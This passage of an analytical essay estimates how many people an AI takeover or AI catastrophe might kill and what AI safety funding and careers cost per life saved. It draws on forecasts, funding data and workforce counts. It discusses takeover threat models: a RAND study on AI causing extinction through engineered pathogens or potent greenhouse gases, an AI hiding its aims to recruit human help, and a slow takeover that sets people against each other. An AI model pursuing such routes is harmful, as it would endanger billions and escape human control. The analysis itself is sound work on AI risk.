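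This still doesn't bring the fatality fraction to one. In the comments below the essay, Soares called it "moderately likely" that an AI would care slightly about something like humans, but expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity, which Soares counts as killing us. Soares also found it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, and said the essay was not arguing for high confidence about which of these fates awaits us. For Soares they hardly differ, because humanity loses the wider universe in all of them. A calculation that counts only people alive today, however, has to distinguish between them.

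Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths. In the same discussion, Greenblatt started with a 50% chance that the AIs would kill more than 99% of people, lowered it to about a third after more thought, and later to perhaps 20%. More recently, Christiano wrote that if we lose control of superintelligence "then most people could die" (quoted in Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). This wording leaves open the possibility that well under 100% of people would die.

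### An estimate with two peaks

Another reader of Greenblatt's notes expects either very few deaths or nearly total death. If the oceans began to boil, people would fight back, and an AI that had already killed billions would find it safer to kill the survivors than to live alongside them. Defenses also tend to fail all at once. In a pandemic, hospitals hold down deaths until patients overwhelm them, when deaths jump. The reader compares this pattern to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of the fatal ones, about half kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share of the passengers.

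This reader gives a 29% chance that humanity goes extinct or survives only as a tiny remnant kept as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills less than 1%. These probabilities cover all futures, including those without a takeover. If an average of half of all people die in the 8% case, the expected share killed is 0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.33, or about 2.7 billion people.

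The reader then says that, given a takeover, expected fatalities are around 89%. This is 33% divided by the 37% chance of the two deadlier outcomes, so the reader is assuming that every takeover kills at least 1% of people. If another 10 percentage points of the reader's 63% were takeovers with hardly any deaths, the fatality fraction would be 33 ÷ 47, or 70%. A good part of the difference between 89% and Greenblatt's 50% could therefore come from which events count as a takeover.

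The two peaks don't affect the cost per life, because expected deaths depend only on the average. Greenblatt's 35% for cases without extinction is an average, and it could describe nearly everyone dying in about a third of those cases and nearly nobody dying in the rest. Expected deaths would be the same if exactly 35% of people died every time, though the difference would matter to someone planning for survivors.

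With Samotsvety's 25% chance of takeover and 8.3 billion people alive, the three views give these totals:

| View of a takeover | Fatality fraction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 50% | 1.04 billion |
| Two peaks | 89% | 1.85 billion |
| Everyone dies | 100% | 2.08 billion |

The highest estimate of the fatality fraction is only twice the lowest, while the probabilities in the previous section differed by a factor of 66. Greenblatt and the reader agree that the fraction should hardly affect what anyone does about AI risk. A factor of two still matters to someone who compares costs per life closely, and the fraction could be much lower than any of these estimates if AIs took power gradually and peacefully.

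### Catastrophes without a takeover

An estimate of the share of people an AI takeover would kill does not cover AI catastrophes in which humans stay in charge. An AI might try to seize power, kill a great many people and fail. Greenblatt includes failed attempts that come before a successful takeover, but attempts after which humans keep control permanently have to be counted separately. The more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from causing something like a pandemic. Greenblatt adds that some measures could reduce these deaths even if they don't prevent a takeover in the long run. Someone counting only extinctions or takeovers would miss that benefit.

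People could also use AI to kill, either by designing a pathogen with its help or by fighting a war that AI makes more likely or more destructive. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes three routes to such a war. Fast weapons development could convince great powers that whoever falls behind loses everything, AI could help invent weapons worse than nuclear ones, and automated systems could miscalculate or undermine nuclear deterrence. When one reader suggested that a rogue AI might start a nuclear war as a shortcut to power, Greenblatt guessed that a large exchange would kill fewer than a quarter of all people, with under a billion dying in the initial attacks.

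If a terrorist group uses a chatbot to help make a virus, one forecaster may classify the resulting deaths as an AI catastrophe and another as an engineered pandemic. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. If AI doubled that risk, the extra 0.8 percentage points would add at least 6.6 million expected deaths. Adding separate forecasts for AI and for pathogens could count those deaths twice, or miss them if both groups of forecasters excluded them.

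Much smaller disasters are far more likely, but they add little to the expected death toll. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. If such an event killed 50 people, that would be 31 expected deaths. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses a higher threshold, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave at least a 10% chance of harm on that scale within five years in 18 of 24 risk areas. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that they gave a 21% chance for weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm. With exactly a million deaths, that would be 210,000 expected deaths, compared with 31.5 million from the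 superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction. The number might be far lower, since an event can cost $100 billion without killing anyone.

### Forecasts of a tenth of humanity dying

The best available forecasts for the middle of the range are about AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The 2022 tournament asked for these alongside its forecasts of extinction, and the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to a panel of experts in 2026, with separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median answers:

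| Forecasters | Over 10% die, by 2050 | Extinction, by 2050 | Over 10% die, by 2100 | Extinction, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 5% | 1.1% | 12% | 3% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | 1% | – | 2% | – |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 5% | – | 10% | – |

The 2026 figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). With rapid AI progress, the 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 implies at least 83 million expected deaths, and with slow progress the 2% chance implies at least 16.6 million. These are minimums because the question sets no upper limit on deaths. The question also leaves out slower disasters, such as one that kills a third of humanity over thirty years.

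Extinction also kills more than 10% of people, so the forecasts for catastrophe and extinction overlap. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* lists at least 22 million expected deaths from AI catastrophes by 2100 and 39.3 million from extinction. Adding those numbers would count some of the extinction deaths twice. Subtracting the probability of extinction from the probability of catastrophe gives the probability of a catastrophe that falls short of extinction. This is not strictly valid because the forecasts are medians, but it is close enough for a rough comparison.

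For the superforecasters, this leaves a 1.75% chance by 2100 of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity but not everyone. If such catastrophes kill 10% of people on average, they add 14.5 million expected deaths to the 31.5 million from extinction. At an average of 22% they add as many as extinction does, and at 30% they add 43.6 million. For the 2022 experts, they add as many as extinction at an average of 33%.

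The years to 2050 matter most to people alive today. For that period, the superforecasters give a 0.70% chance of a catastrophe short of extinction and a 0.03% chance of extinction. Even if the smaller catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, it would account for more than twice as many expected deaths as extinction.

The gap was even wider among the superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers. According to Hadshar, the top fifth by that measure gave a median of 1.82% for catastrophe by 2100 and 0.088% for extinction. Counting only extinction would miss about two thirds of the expected deaths, and more if the typical catastrophe kills more than 10% of people.

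The participants' reasons help explain the gap. Those who doubted that AI could cause extinction argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would have little incentive to hunt them down. These are reasons to expect some survivors, but they do little to show that the other eight billion people would be safe.

### Killing the last survivors

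A 2025 study by RAND, a research organization, examined how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team of three tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try.

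RAND's "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" examined three ways an AI might kill everyone. Nuclear weapons probably wouldn't, even if an AI fired all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. People are too spread out, the smoke would not match the ash from the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland. Pathogens were a plausible threat. A combination of them could probably be made nearly 100% lethal, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The third way was to heat the planet with industrial gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons, less than the weight of plastic that humans produce each year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable.

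To cause human extinction, an AI would need four things: the goal of doing so, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to get human help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident, though someone could plausibly build an AI with all four.

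The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI which had already taken control would not need to act quickly. It could order one part of the population to kill another, or have a few people build weapons under a false pretext, and it would have billions of years to finish. This is a good answer to RAND's claim about difficulty, but an AI that acted slowly would kill far fewer people alive today than one that acted at once, because almost all of them will have died anyway after about a century. Greenblatt's 25% for extinction has a similar complication, since it includes any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years. The 50% refers to people now living, so it is the figure to use here.

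RAND's question also matters far more to someone who counts future generations. Vermeer notes that a pathogen with 99.99% lethality would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and that a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Those survivors could prevent nearly all of the loss if future people count, but moving from 99.99% to 100% raises the death toll among people alive today by only a hundredth of a percent. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) similarly argues that a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone across all the environments people inhabit and left the rest unable to survive or reproduce. Someone could accept all of this, put the chance of extinction close to zero, and still expect billions of deaths.

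### Takeovers that kill nobody

Counting only people alive today, preventing an AI takeover saves no lives if everyone would still have lived out a natural lifespan, even if they would have lost all control over their future. Stopping an AI that would let everyone live but prevent any more births also saves no lives, even though humanity would otherwise be extinct in a little over a century.

Many people would consider these outcomes among the worst that could happen, and Greenblatt mentions possible fates for living people that are as bad as death or worse. One could add a separate value for lost freedom or suffering, but the result would no longer be a number of lives saved. These outcomes count as zero because the method counts only deaths, so a low figure for expected deaths is not evidence that a takeover would be tolerable.

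Some survey estimates imply fewer expected deaths if they include outcomes in which nobody dies. The 5% median from Grace and colleagues covers severe disempowerment as well as extinction. It would mean 415 million expected deaths if everyone died in both cases, but 207.5 million if half of that probability belongs to outcomes in which nobody dies. Respondents were not asked how they would divide the probability between these outcomes.

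The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* is even harder to use in this way. It brought together people skeptical of AI risk and people concerned about it, and their forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 stayed roughly 20 percentage points apart. But the skeptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Very low well-being need not involve any deaths, and nearly all of those thousand years lie beyond the lifetime of anyone now alive. The two groups could therefore agree on this forecast and still disagree about how many living people AI will kill.

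## Risk reduction bought per dollar

The formula also needs the share of the risk that a sum of money removes, which is the input people know least about. If humanity survives the century, nobody will know how much safety work contributed, let alone a single grant. Some people choose a round number. Others work out what a large team of researchers would cost and guess how much risk it would remove. One can also work backwards from the least effective grant that a large funder expects to make.

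### A billion dollars for one percent

Lewis assumed a 1% risk of human extinction from any cause this century, spread evenly, or 0.01% a year. Lewis also assumed that a project costing $1 billion a year would cut this risk by a relative 1%. That figure came from work by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie on biological threats, so it isn't an estimate of what AI safety work can do. Under these assumptions, spending $1 billion in one year lowers that year's risk from 0.01% to 0.0099%, or by one in a million. With 247 billion life-years at stake, this saves an expected 247,000 life-years at about $4,000 each.

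But Lewis published a mean of $9,200, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. The mean is higher because Lewis used probability distributions for the uncertain inputs and averaged the resulting costs, which gives a lot of weight to the cases where the money achieves little. If a $1 billion project is equally likely to save 100,000 or 500,000 life-years, each life-year costs either $10,000 or $2,000, an average of $6,000. But the project saves 300,000 life-years in expectation, and $1 billion divided by 300,000 is $3,333.

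The cost per expected life-year is therefore lower than Lewis's headline figure of $9,200. In Lewis's model, $1 billion saves about 330,000 life-years in expectation, or one for every $3,000. At 32.5 years per person, that is about $100,000 per life, compared with $300,000 using the headline figure. Lewis also warned that the choice of distribution alone could change the mean by a factor of two.

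The estimate of $125 per life relies on a similar-sounding assumption, that $1 billion buys a 1% relative cut in risk. It comes from a March 2017 comment on Plant's *Intuition Jousting* (2017), an essay about how people argue over moral intuitions. A later reply credits the estimate to "Rob W", almost certainly Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. Wiblin offered the inputs, including a 10% risk over 50 years, as what someone with a strong belief in AI risk "could reasonably" think, and added that he was probably not quite so optimistic.

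Lewis's single-number inputs give about $132,000 per life, roughly a thousand times as much as Wiblin's. Wiblin's tenfold higher risk explains a factor of ten. The remaining factor of a hundred comes from different assumptions about how long the benefit lasts. Wiblin assumes that spending a billion dollars lowers the risk for the full 50 years, while Lewis assumes it lowers the risk for one year, so someone would have to spend another billion every year for a century. Either assumption could be right, depending on the work funded. A better training method keeps reducing risk for as long as developers use it, but a team that monitors AI systems protects people only while someone pays its salaries.

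Both calculations count only deaths from extinction. A reader of Lewis's post pointed out that most work to prevent extinction also makes smaller catastrophes less likely, and said they would not be surprised if counting those catastrophes made the work ten times as valuable. That fits the forecasts in the previous section, where catastrophes short of extinction account for a large share of expected deaths.

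### Putting a price on research

In 2017, Alex Barry and Denise Melchin built the Causal Networks Model as summer research fellows at the Centre for Effective Altruism to compare spending on different causes, from malaria nets to meat substitutes. They assumed a 7% chance of existential catastrophe from all sources by 2050 and guessed that 10,000 researchers working for a decade would halve that chance. At $50,000 per researcher per year, their work would cost $5 billion.

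The benefit is measured in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poor health counts for less. If extinction would take 25 QALYs from each of 7 billion people, cutting the risk by 3.5 percentage points saves about 6 billion QALYs at 82 cents each, or about $20 per life.

In a 2018 comment on Lewis's post, Barry gave a more cautious estimate, in which the same researchers lower the risk by one percentage point, from 7% to 6%, for £5 billion. Barry counted 25 QALYs for each of the 9.8 billion people expected to be alive in 2050, so the reduction would save an expected 2.45 billion QALYs at about £2 per QALY, or about £51 per life. However, many of those 9.8 billion people had not been born when Barry wrote.

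Barry no longer believed even this version. Barry now considered the 7% "extremely high", thought it had come from a survey at a conference, and described the effect of the research as "just pulled from the air". Barry concluded that the cost per QALY should be at least 10 to 100 times higher, or £20 to £200, which is roughly £500 to £5,000 per life. Lewis's inputs imply a price of $10 trillion per percentage point, which Barry thought was better justified.

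The salary assumption also looks much too low. One reader of the original findings thought $50,000 was about ten times too low, and added that doubling the money would buy much less than twice the research because few people can do it well. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that a safety employee at one of four AI companies cost between $300,000 and $600,000 a year, including overheads. Barry replied that even at $500,000 the model would give about $10 per QALY. The low salary was partly meant to allow for diminishing returns, since one more researcher now should achieve more than the average member of a field of 10,000.

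The published results also look too high. Barry and Melchin list the model's default result for research as 0.05 percentage points of risk removed per $1 million, about 70 times what their stated inputs imply. At that rate, $140 million would remove the entire 7% risk. Their default for policy work is 0.13 points per $1 million, so $54 million would be enough. The AI safety field has since spent far more than either sum, and few people think the danger is over. Barry and Melchin had warned that they had already found mistakes of "a few orders of magnitude" in the model and that its results were at most a reason to do more research.

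### From $16 to $12,000

A more elaborate estimate began with the Oxford Prioritisation Project, a group deciding where to give £10,000. Its model of AI safety drew on work by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to a comment on Barry and Melchin's findings, the project's result for AI was about ten times less favorable than theirs.

In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) adapted the project's model to compare spending on making artificial general intelligence safe with spending on preparing for a global loss of electricity. They raised the cost of a researcher, dropped one calculation method, and used the marginal effect of researchers instead of the average. These changes, along with changes to the distributions, roughly doubled the estimated cost-effectiveness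 of AI safety and made the estimate much more uncertain.

They then estimated what one more dollar would achieve after the field had spent $3 billion, and reported a cost of $16 to $12,000 per expected life saved in the present generation. The calculation behind this range is unpublished, but it can be roughly reconstructed from the paper's estimate that each extra dollar raises the value of the long-term future by 8 to 5,000 parts in a quadrillion. If that gain comes entirely from preventing human extinction, each dollar reduces the probability that everyone dies by the same amount. Multiplying this reduction by the 7.9 billion people alive in 2021 gives the expected lives saved per dollar, which works out to about $25 to $16,000 per life. This is close enough to the reported range to suggest that the unpublished calculation was similar but used slightly different inputs.

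The ends of the range differ by a factor of 750, and the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about $440. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on that scale, and the range covers the middle 90% of it, the average number of lives saved per dollar is 7.6 times the median. The cost per expected life is then about $60, which is lower than the midpoint for the same reason as with Lewis's estimate. Most of the expected benefit comes from the small chance that safety work is extremely effective, where the evidence is weakest.

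Denkenberger and colleagues tested how sensitive their results were to the electricity inputs, but not to the AI safety inputs. They were also mainly interested in the ratio between the two causes. A reviewer of their companion paper on emergency food, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, objected that a mediocre case for food could look excellent next to a poor case for AI. Since Denkenberger works on disaster preparation, readers might expect any bias to make AI safety look too expensive. Still, the range shows how uncertain the answer is, which Wiblin's and Barry's figures do not.

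### Open Philanthropy's last dollar

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst there, discussed its "last dollar" in Wiblin and Harris's interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021). A foundation that intends to spend all its money will eventually make a final, least effective grant. It should fund a project today only if the project does at least as much good per dollar as that grant would.

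Cotra's estimate for the last dollar was $200 trillion per world saved. At that rate, a billion dollars would lower the probability of existential catastrophe by 5 in a million, or 0.0005 percentage points. This works out to $200 million per microdoom.

If an existential catastrophe would kill everyone, dividing $200 trillion by 8.3 billion people gives a cost of about $24,000 per present life saved. If it would kill half of humanity, the cost is about $48,000 per life.

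The $24,000 figure is often a poor guide to what the average AI safety grant costs per life saved. Cotra based it on research that would speed up the response to new pathogens, and meant it to be conservative. A foundation would expect its better grants to do more. The figure is therefore best read as the highest price Open Philanthropy thought it would ever need to pay.

### Logarithmic returns

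Wiblin's and Barry's estimates treat every dollar as equally useful, which is unlikely if donors fund the best projects first. Denkenberger and colleagues used logarithmic returns, an assumption they took from Cotton-Barratt. With *k* as a constant that depends on how tractable the problem is, the two rules are:

> risk reduction from raising total spending from A to B = k × ln(B ÷ A)

> risk reduction from the next dollar = k ÷ total spending so far

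Under the first rule, each doubling of total spending reduces risk by the same amount. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion achieves as much as going from $2 billion to $4 billion, although the second step costs twice as much. The second rule is the slope of the first, so a dollar added to a field that has already spent $3 billion reduces risk a third as much as a dollar added at $1 billion.

Assuming logarithmic returns makes sense when nobody knows how hard a problem is. If a solution is as likely to cost between $10 million and $100 million as between $100 million and $1 billion, each tenfold increase in spending adds the same chance of solving the problem.

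Preparing for a loss of electricity shows how steeply returns can decline. Denkenberger and colleagues estimated that people had spent less than $100,000 on it and that a full program would cost about $30 million, a 300-fold increase. If returns are logarithmic, the first new dollar is worth about 50 times the program's average (300 divided by its natural logarithm, 5.7), and the last is worth about a sixth of the average. Applying the first dollar's value to the whole program would overstate the benefits about 50-fold.

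The reviewer who criticized the food paper's comparison with AI was also surprised that nobody had tested other assumptions about how returns change with spending. The reviewer thought of the roughly $86 million as the price of inventing a new food, so that each dollar is worth nothing until the last one completes the invention. The team answered that the work has several stages, and that early research is cheap and already raises the chance of success. This seems right for most research programs, but a campaign for a law may be closer to the reviewer's description, since the law protects nobody unless it passes.

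Logarithmic returns also can't hold at the extremes. They imply that the next dollar has an almost infinite effect when spending is close to zero, and that enough money would remove more than 100% of the risk. The rule is only useful for comparing moderate changes in a field that already exists, such as AI safety since 2017.

### What the field spends now

Annual estimates for AI safety cover different things, so the growth between them is only approximate.

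| Year | Estimated spending | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | The whole field |
| 2019 | $40 million | Funders connected to effective altruism |
| 2023 | $80 million | Three main funds |
| 2023 | $32 million a year | Safety teams at four AI companies |
| 2024 | $450–750 million | Philanthropy for AI safety and security |
| 2026 | About $1 billion | Philanthropy, rough sum |

The figures up to 2023 come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which excludes work on topics such as fairness, privacy and disinformation. The $80 million consists of $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (funded mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn), and about $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. The company figure is a guess based on team sizes and salaries, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

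The 2024 figure follows from Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which puts climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion, about 20 times the amount for AI safety and security. Some of the jump from 2023 probably reflects a broader definition.

AI safety donations rose sharply in 2026, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest published that July. Coefficient Giving was more than doubling its donations from the year before. Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises large donors, saw its all-time total for AI risk grow from $89 million to $266 million in six months, a rate of $354 million a year. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, planned to give up to $100 million, though it also funds other causes. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $130 million in grants and planned to give $1 billion across all its causes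 during the year.

By comparison, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has hardly grown. It gave $34 million in 2025, including about $29 million (86%) for AI work, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. It planned to give a total of $20 million to $40 million in 2026.

The bulletin calls Coefficient Giving the biggest funder "by far", so Coefficient presumably gives more than Longview's $354 million. With the other funders included, philanthropy for AI safety probably comes to about $1 billion in 2026. This total may count some money twice, because funders also give to each other, and it leaves out government programs and what AI companies now spend on their own safety teams.

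### What growth does to the old estimates

Under logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar depends on how much has already been spent. The field had spent about $500 million by the end of 2023. Adding $600 million for 2024, perhaps $800 million for 2025 and $1 billion for 2026 gives a total of about $3 billion. The field has just reached the level of spending for which Denkenberger and colleagues made their estimate, so their range of $16 to $12,000 needs no correction for growth.

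Wiblin's $125 does need one. In early 2017 the field had probably spent something like $30 million in total. If Wiblin's $1 billion had come on top of that, total spending would have grown 34-fold:

> 1% = k × ln(1,030 ÷ 30), so k = 0.28%

> next $1 billion today = 0.28% × ln(4 ÷ 3) = 0.08%

The same sum now removes about a twelfth as much of the risk, and the cost per life rises from $125 to about $1,500. If the field's total is really $6 billion with company spending included, the cost per life is about $2,900.

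The first dollar after $30 million is worth 100 times as much as the first dollar after $3 billion. The correction to Wiblin's figure is much smaller than that, because his figure was an average over a whole billion dollars, most of which he would have spent after the best opportunities were gone.

Barry and Melchin's original $20 per life changes less, because it was an average over $5 billion. For the next $5 billion, the same method gives about $105 per life, before correcting for the salaries or the probability of catastrophe. Lewis's estimate is for a generic project to prevent extinction, so it does not depend on how much the AI safety field has spent. Cotra's estimate is for the last dollar the foundation will spend, so it would change only if the foundation or other donors turned out to have more money than Cotra expected.

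*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville 2026) cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate of $370 billion in philanthropic assets, which could support $37 billion to $100 billion a year in spending on all causes. Chuzeville warns of a possible "funding shock" and asks how much of the money AI safety could use well. If the field received a tenth of the lower figure, or $3.7 billion a year, the new funding would match all AI safety spending to date within about ten months. Assuming logarithmic returns, the next dollar would then do half as much good as it does now. At $1 billion a year, the same decline would take three years.

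The correction for growth assumes that *k* has not changed since 2017, but it may well have risen. Researchers now have capable AI systems to study, whereas much early work had to be theoretical because they lacked such systems. Coefficient Giving says that advances in AI were increasing the returns to technical safety research, and that it was slow to act on this and is now trying to catch up. It also sees many more concrete projects to fund than in the recent past. If *k* is twelve times what it was in 2017, Wiblin's original $125 still holds. Nobody has measured either effect, so the corrected $1,500 accounts only for growth.

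### A dollar's value depends on who gives it

Coefficient Giving says it can usually offer outside donors projects two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of its money. Some projects, such as certain conservative policy groups, are a poor fit for Good Ventures. Others need a variety of funders to be credible. A group working on European policy, for example, benefits from recognizably European donors. Many organizations also want no more than half of their money to come from one source, so a dollar from someone else can let them accept another from Good Ventures.

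If a marginal Good Ventures grant saved a life for $1,500, these opportunities would save one for $300 to $750. The $1,500 is an illustration, because Coefficient Giving does not publish a cost per life for its AI grants. Coefficient Giving was also trying to recruit donors when it made the claim. The extra dollar from Good Ventures is not free either, since Good Ventures could have spent it elsewhere.

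### Estimates for particular programs

A donor choosing between AI safety organizations will find almost no public estimates of how many lives each saves per dollar. One explanation, offered in the comments on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, is that few people are good at this kind of analysis and that publishing criticism of colleagues in a small field is unpleasant. Large funders such as Open Philanthropy and Longview have little reason to publish their assessments, since they will have money either way and publication exposes them to criticism. Recommendations therefore tend to spread by word of mouth.

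Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, reviews ways to decide how much risk reduction a grant should buy before a funder accepts it. Sempere wrote the work several years before first posting it to the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026, and doubts that such an analysis would be worth the effort today, given how idiosyncratic funding institutions are.

One exception is an analysis by Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform for funding projects. They compared YouTube channels about AI safety by minutes of viewing per dollar, adjusted for the quality of the audience and the message. In April 2026, Chen said Manifund had no other such analyses in progress. The method can show that one channel reaches people more cheaply than another, but turning the result into a cost per life would require an estimate of how much a minute of viewing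 reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe.

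## Risk reduction per researcher

People choosing a career want to know how much risk one more researcher removes, rather than one more dollar. Several have published their own estimates on a forum, one after only a couple of hours of work. The estimates range from less than a tenth of a microdoom per career to several hundred microdooms.

### Three small models from 2023

In 2023 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum published three models of how many microdooms one AI safety career averts. The writer called the models extremely naive and assumed in all three that the existential risk from AI is above 20%.

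The logarithmic model applies the previous section's rule about diminishing returns to people instead of dollars. It starts with 350 people in the field and assumes that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. This formula reproduces the published result:

> risk removed by N people = 20 points × ln(N + 1) ÷ ln(100,001)

Going from 350 to 351 people reduces the risk by 0.0049 percentage points, or 49 microdooms. If an existential catastrophe would kill everyone, that saves about 410,000 expected lives. The ideal workforce size makes little difference to the result, since an ideal of 10 million people would still give 35 microdooms.

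The steep start of the curve is harder to accept, because under this formula the first person lowers the risk by 1.2 percentage points and the first 350 people lower it by 10.2, more than half of what 100,000 could achieve. Doubting that the field had already lowered the risk by ten points by 2023 is therefore a reason to doubt the estimate of 49 microdooms.

The linear model assumes that growth from 350 to 10,000 people would reduce risk by 10 percentage points, with each added person contributing equally. Dividing those 10 points among the 9,650 added people gives about 10 microdooms each.

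The Pareto model accounts for differences between people. It assumes that the 350 people in the field together reduce the risk by 10 percentage points, and that a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect. The mean is 286 microdooms averted per person, but the median is only 31. The top 35 people average around 2,500 each, which pulls the mean above even the 90th percentile of 269.

The Pareto model's mean of 286 microdooms is 10 percentage points divided by 350 people, so it is an average effect and doesn't estimate what a newcomer would add. In the logarithmic model, the first 350 people also remove about 10 percentage points of risk, an average of 291 microdooms each, but the next person removes only 49, about a sixth as much. If newcomers differ from one another as much as the people already in the field, reducing the median by the same proportion lowers it from 31 microdooms to about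 5.

The writer concluded from the three models that one more professional averts at least one microdoom. That conclusion assumes the risk is above 20%, because nobody can remove 20 percentage points from the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. If the ideal workforce of 100,000 removed the whole 0.38%, the 351st person would avert 0.94 microdooms. Someone joining a field of 2,000 would avert less than 0.2, which would still save about 1,400 expected lives.

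### How many people work on AI safety

The estimate of 350 was in line with others from the time. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* estimated that around 300 people were working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI in 2022. A September 2025 count found about 1,100 people. Of these, 620 did technical work at 68 organizations, and 489 worked on policy, governance or advocacy at 45 organizations. The technical side had been growing by about 21% a year.

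That count is too low in some places and too high in others. It lists ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where a member estimated 18. It lists 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where a member thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. It also leaves out many Chinese groups, along with academics who work on safety but don't belong to a safety organization.

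There could be many missing academics. In one tally of machine-learning conferences, the number of accepted safety papers grew more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2026. At 21% a year, it would have grown less than fourfold. Some of the increase probably comes from researchers who now describe similar work as safety research, but an increase this large is hard to explain without many more people working on safety.

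Estimates from 2026 of how many people work on AI safety range from a few hundred to a few thousand, depending heavily on who is included. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that the people working on safety at the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. In April, a writer on the forum LessWrong put the whole field at about 2,000, based on several conversations. *What do I mean by AI Safety?* quotes a newer estimate by 80,000 Hours of "a few thousand people" focused on the most important risks from AGI. One researcher counted only direct work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and arrived at a few hundred.

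Rerunning the logarithmic model with larger workforces, and changing nothing else, gives these results:

| People in the field | Microdooms per extra career | Present lives, if everyone would die |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 49 | 410,000 |
| 1,100 | 16 | 131,000 |
| 2,000 | 9 | 72,000 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 48,000 |

A career that averted 49 microdooms in 2023 therefore averts about 9 if the field now has 2,000 people. The rerun also implies that growth from 350 to 2,000 people lowered existential risk by another three percentage points in about three years. That is a large effect to claim when there is not yet a catastrophe the field can show it prevented.

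### Average impact in an estimate from 2022

The only earlier attempt Hazem found was a 2022 table of what an AI safety career is worth under different opinions about AI. Its creator was considering such a career and wanted to know how far those opinions would have to change before the career stopped looking worthwhile. They would have to change a great deal, since even someone who gave no weight to future generations would have reason to do the work in all but the two most skeptical columns.

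One of the table's inputs was a 10% chance that the research community averts disaster in cases where AI would otherwise be misaligned and safety work could plausibly matter. The table divided this by the expected number of people in the field. A reader objected that the result was an average, not the effect of adding one more person, because 500 people surely have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 have. If 1,000 people have a 10% chance and 500 would have had 8%, the average is 100 microdooms each, but the second 500 people add only 2 percentage points, or 40 microdooms each. These figures assume that disaster is otherwise certain, so they are too high for a reader who thinks it unlikely.

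The reader suggested assuming instead that each doubling of total effort removes a fixed share of the risk, perhaps 5% to 10%:

> share of risk removed = 1 − (1 − share removed per doubling)^(number of doublings)

Adding one person to 1,000 is about 0.0014 of a doubling. At 5% per doubling, that person removes 74 millionths of the risk, and at 10%, 152 millionths. The average method gave 100 millionths, so the correction changes the estimate surprisingly little. This is because the suggested percentages are optimistic about what the first 1,000 people achieve. Growing from one person to 1,000 takes about ten doublings, which would remove 40% of the risk at 5% each and 65% at 10%, compared with the 10% chance of success in the table.

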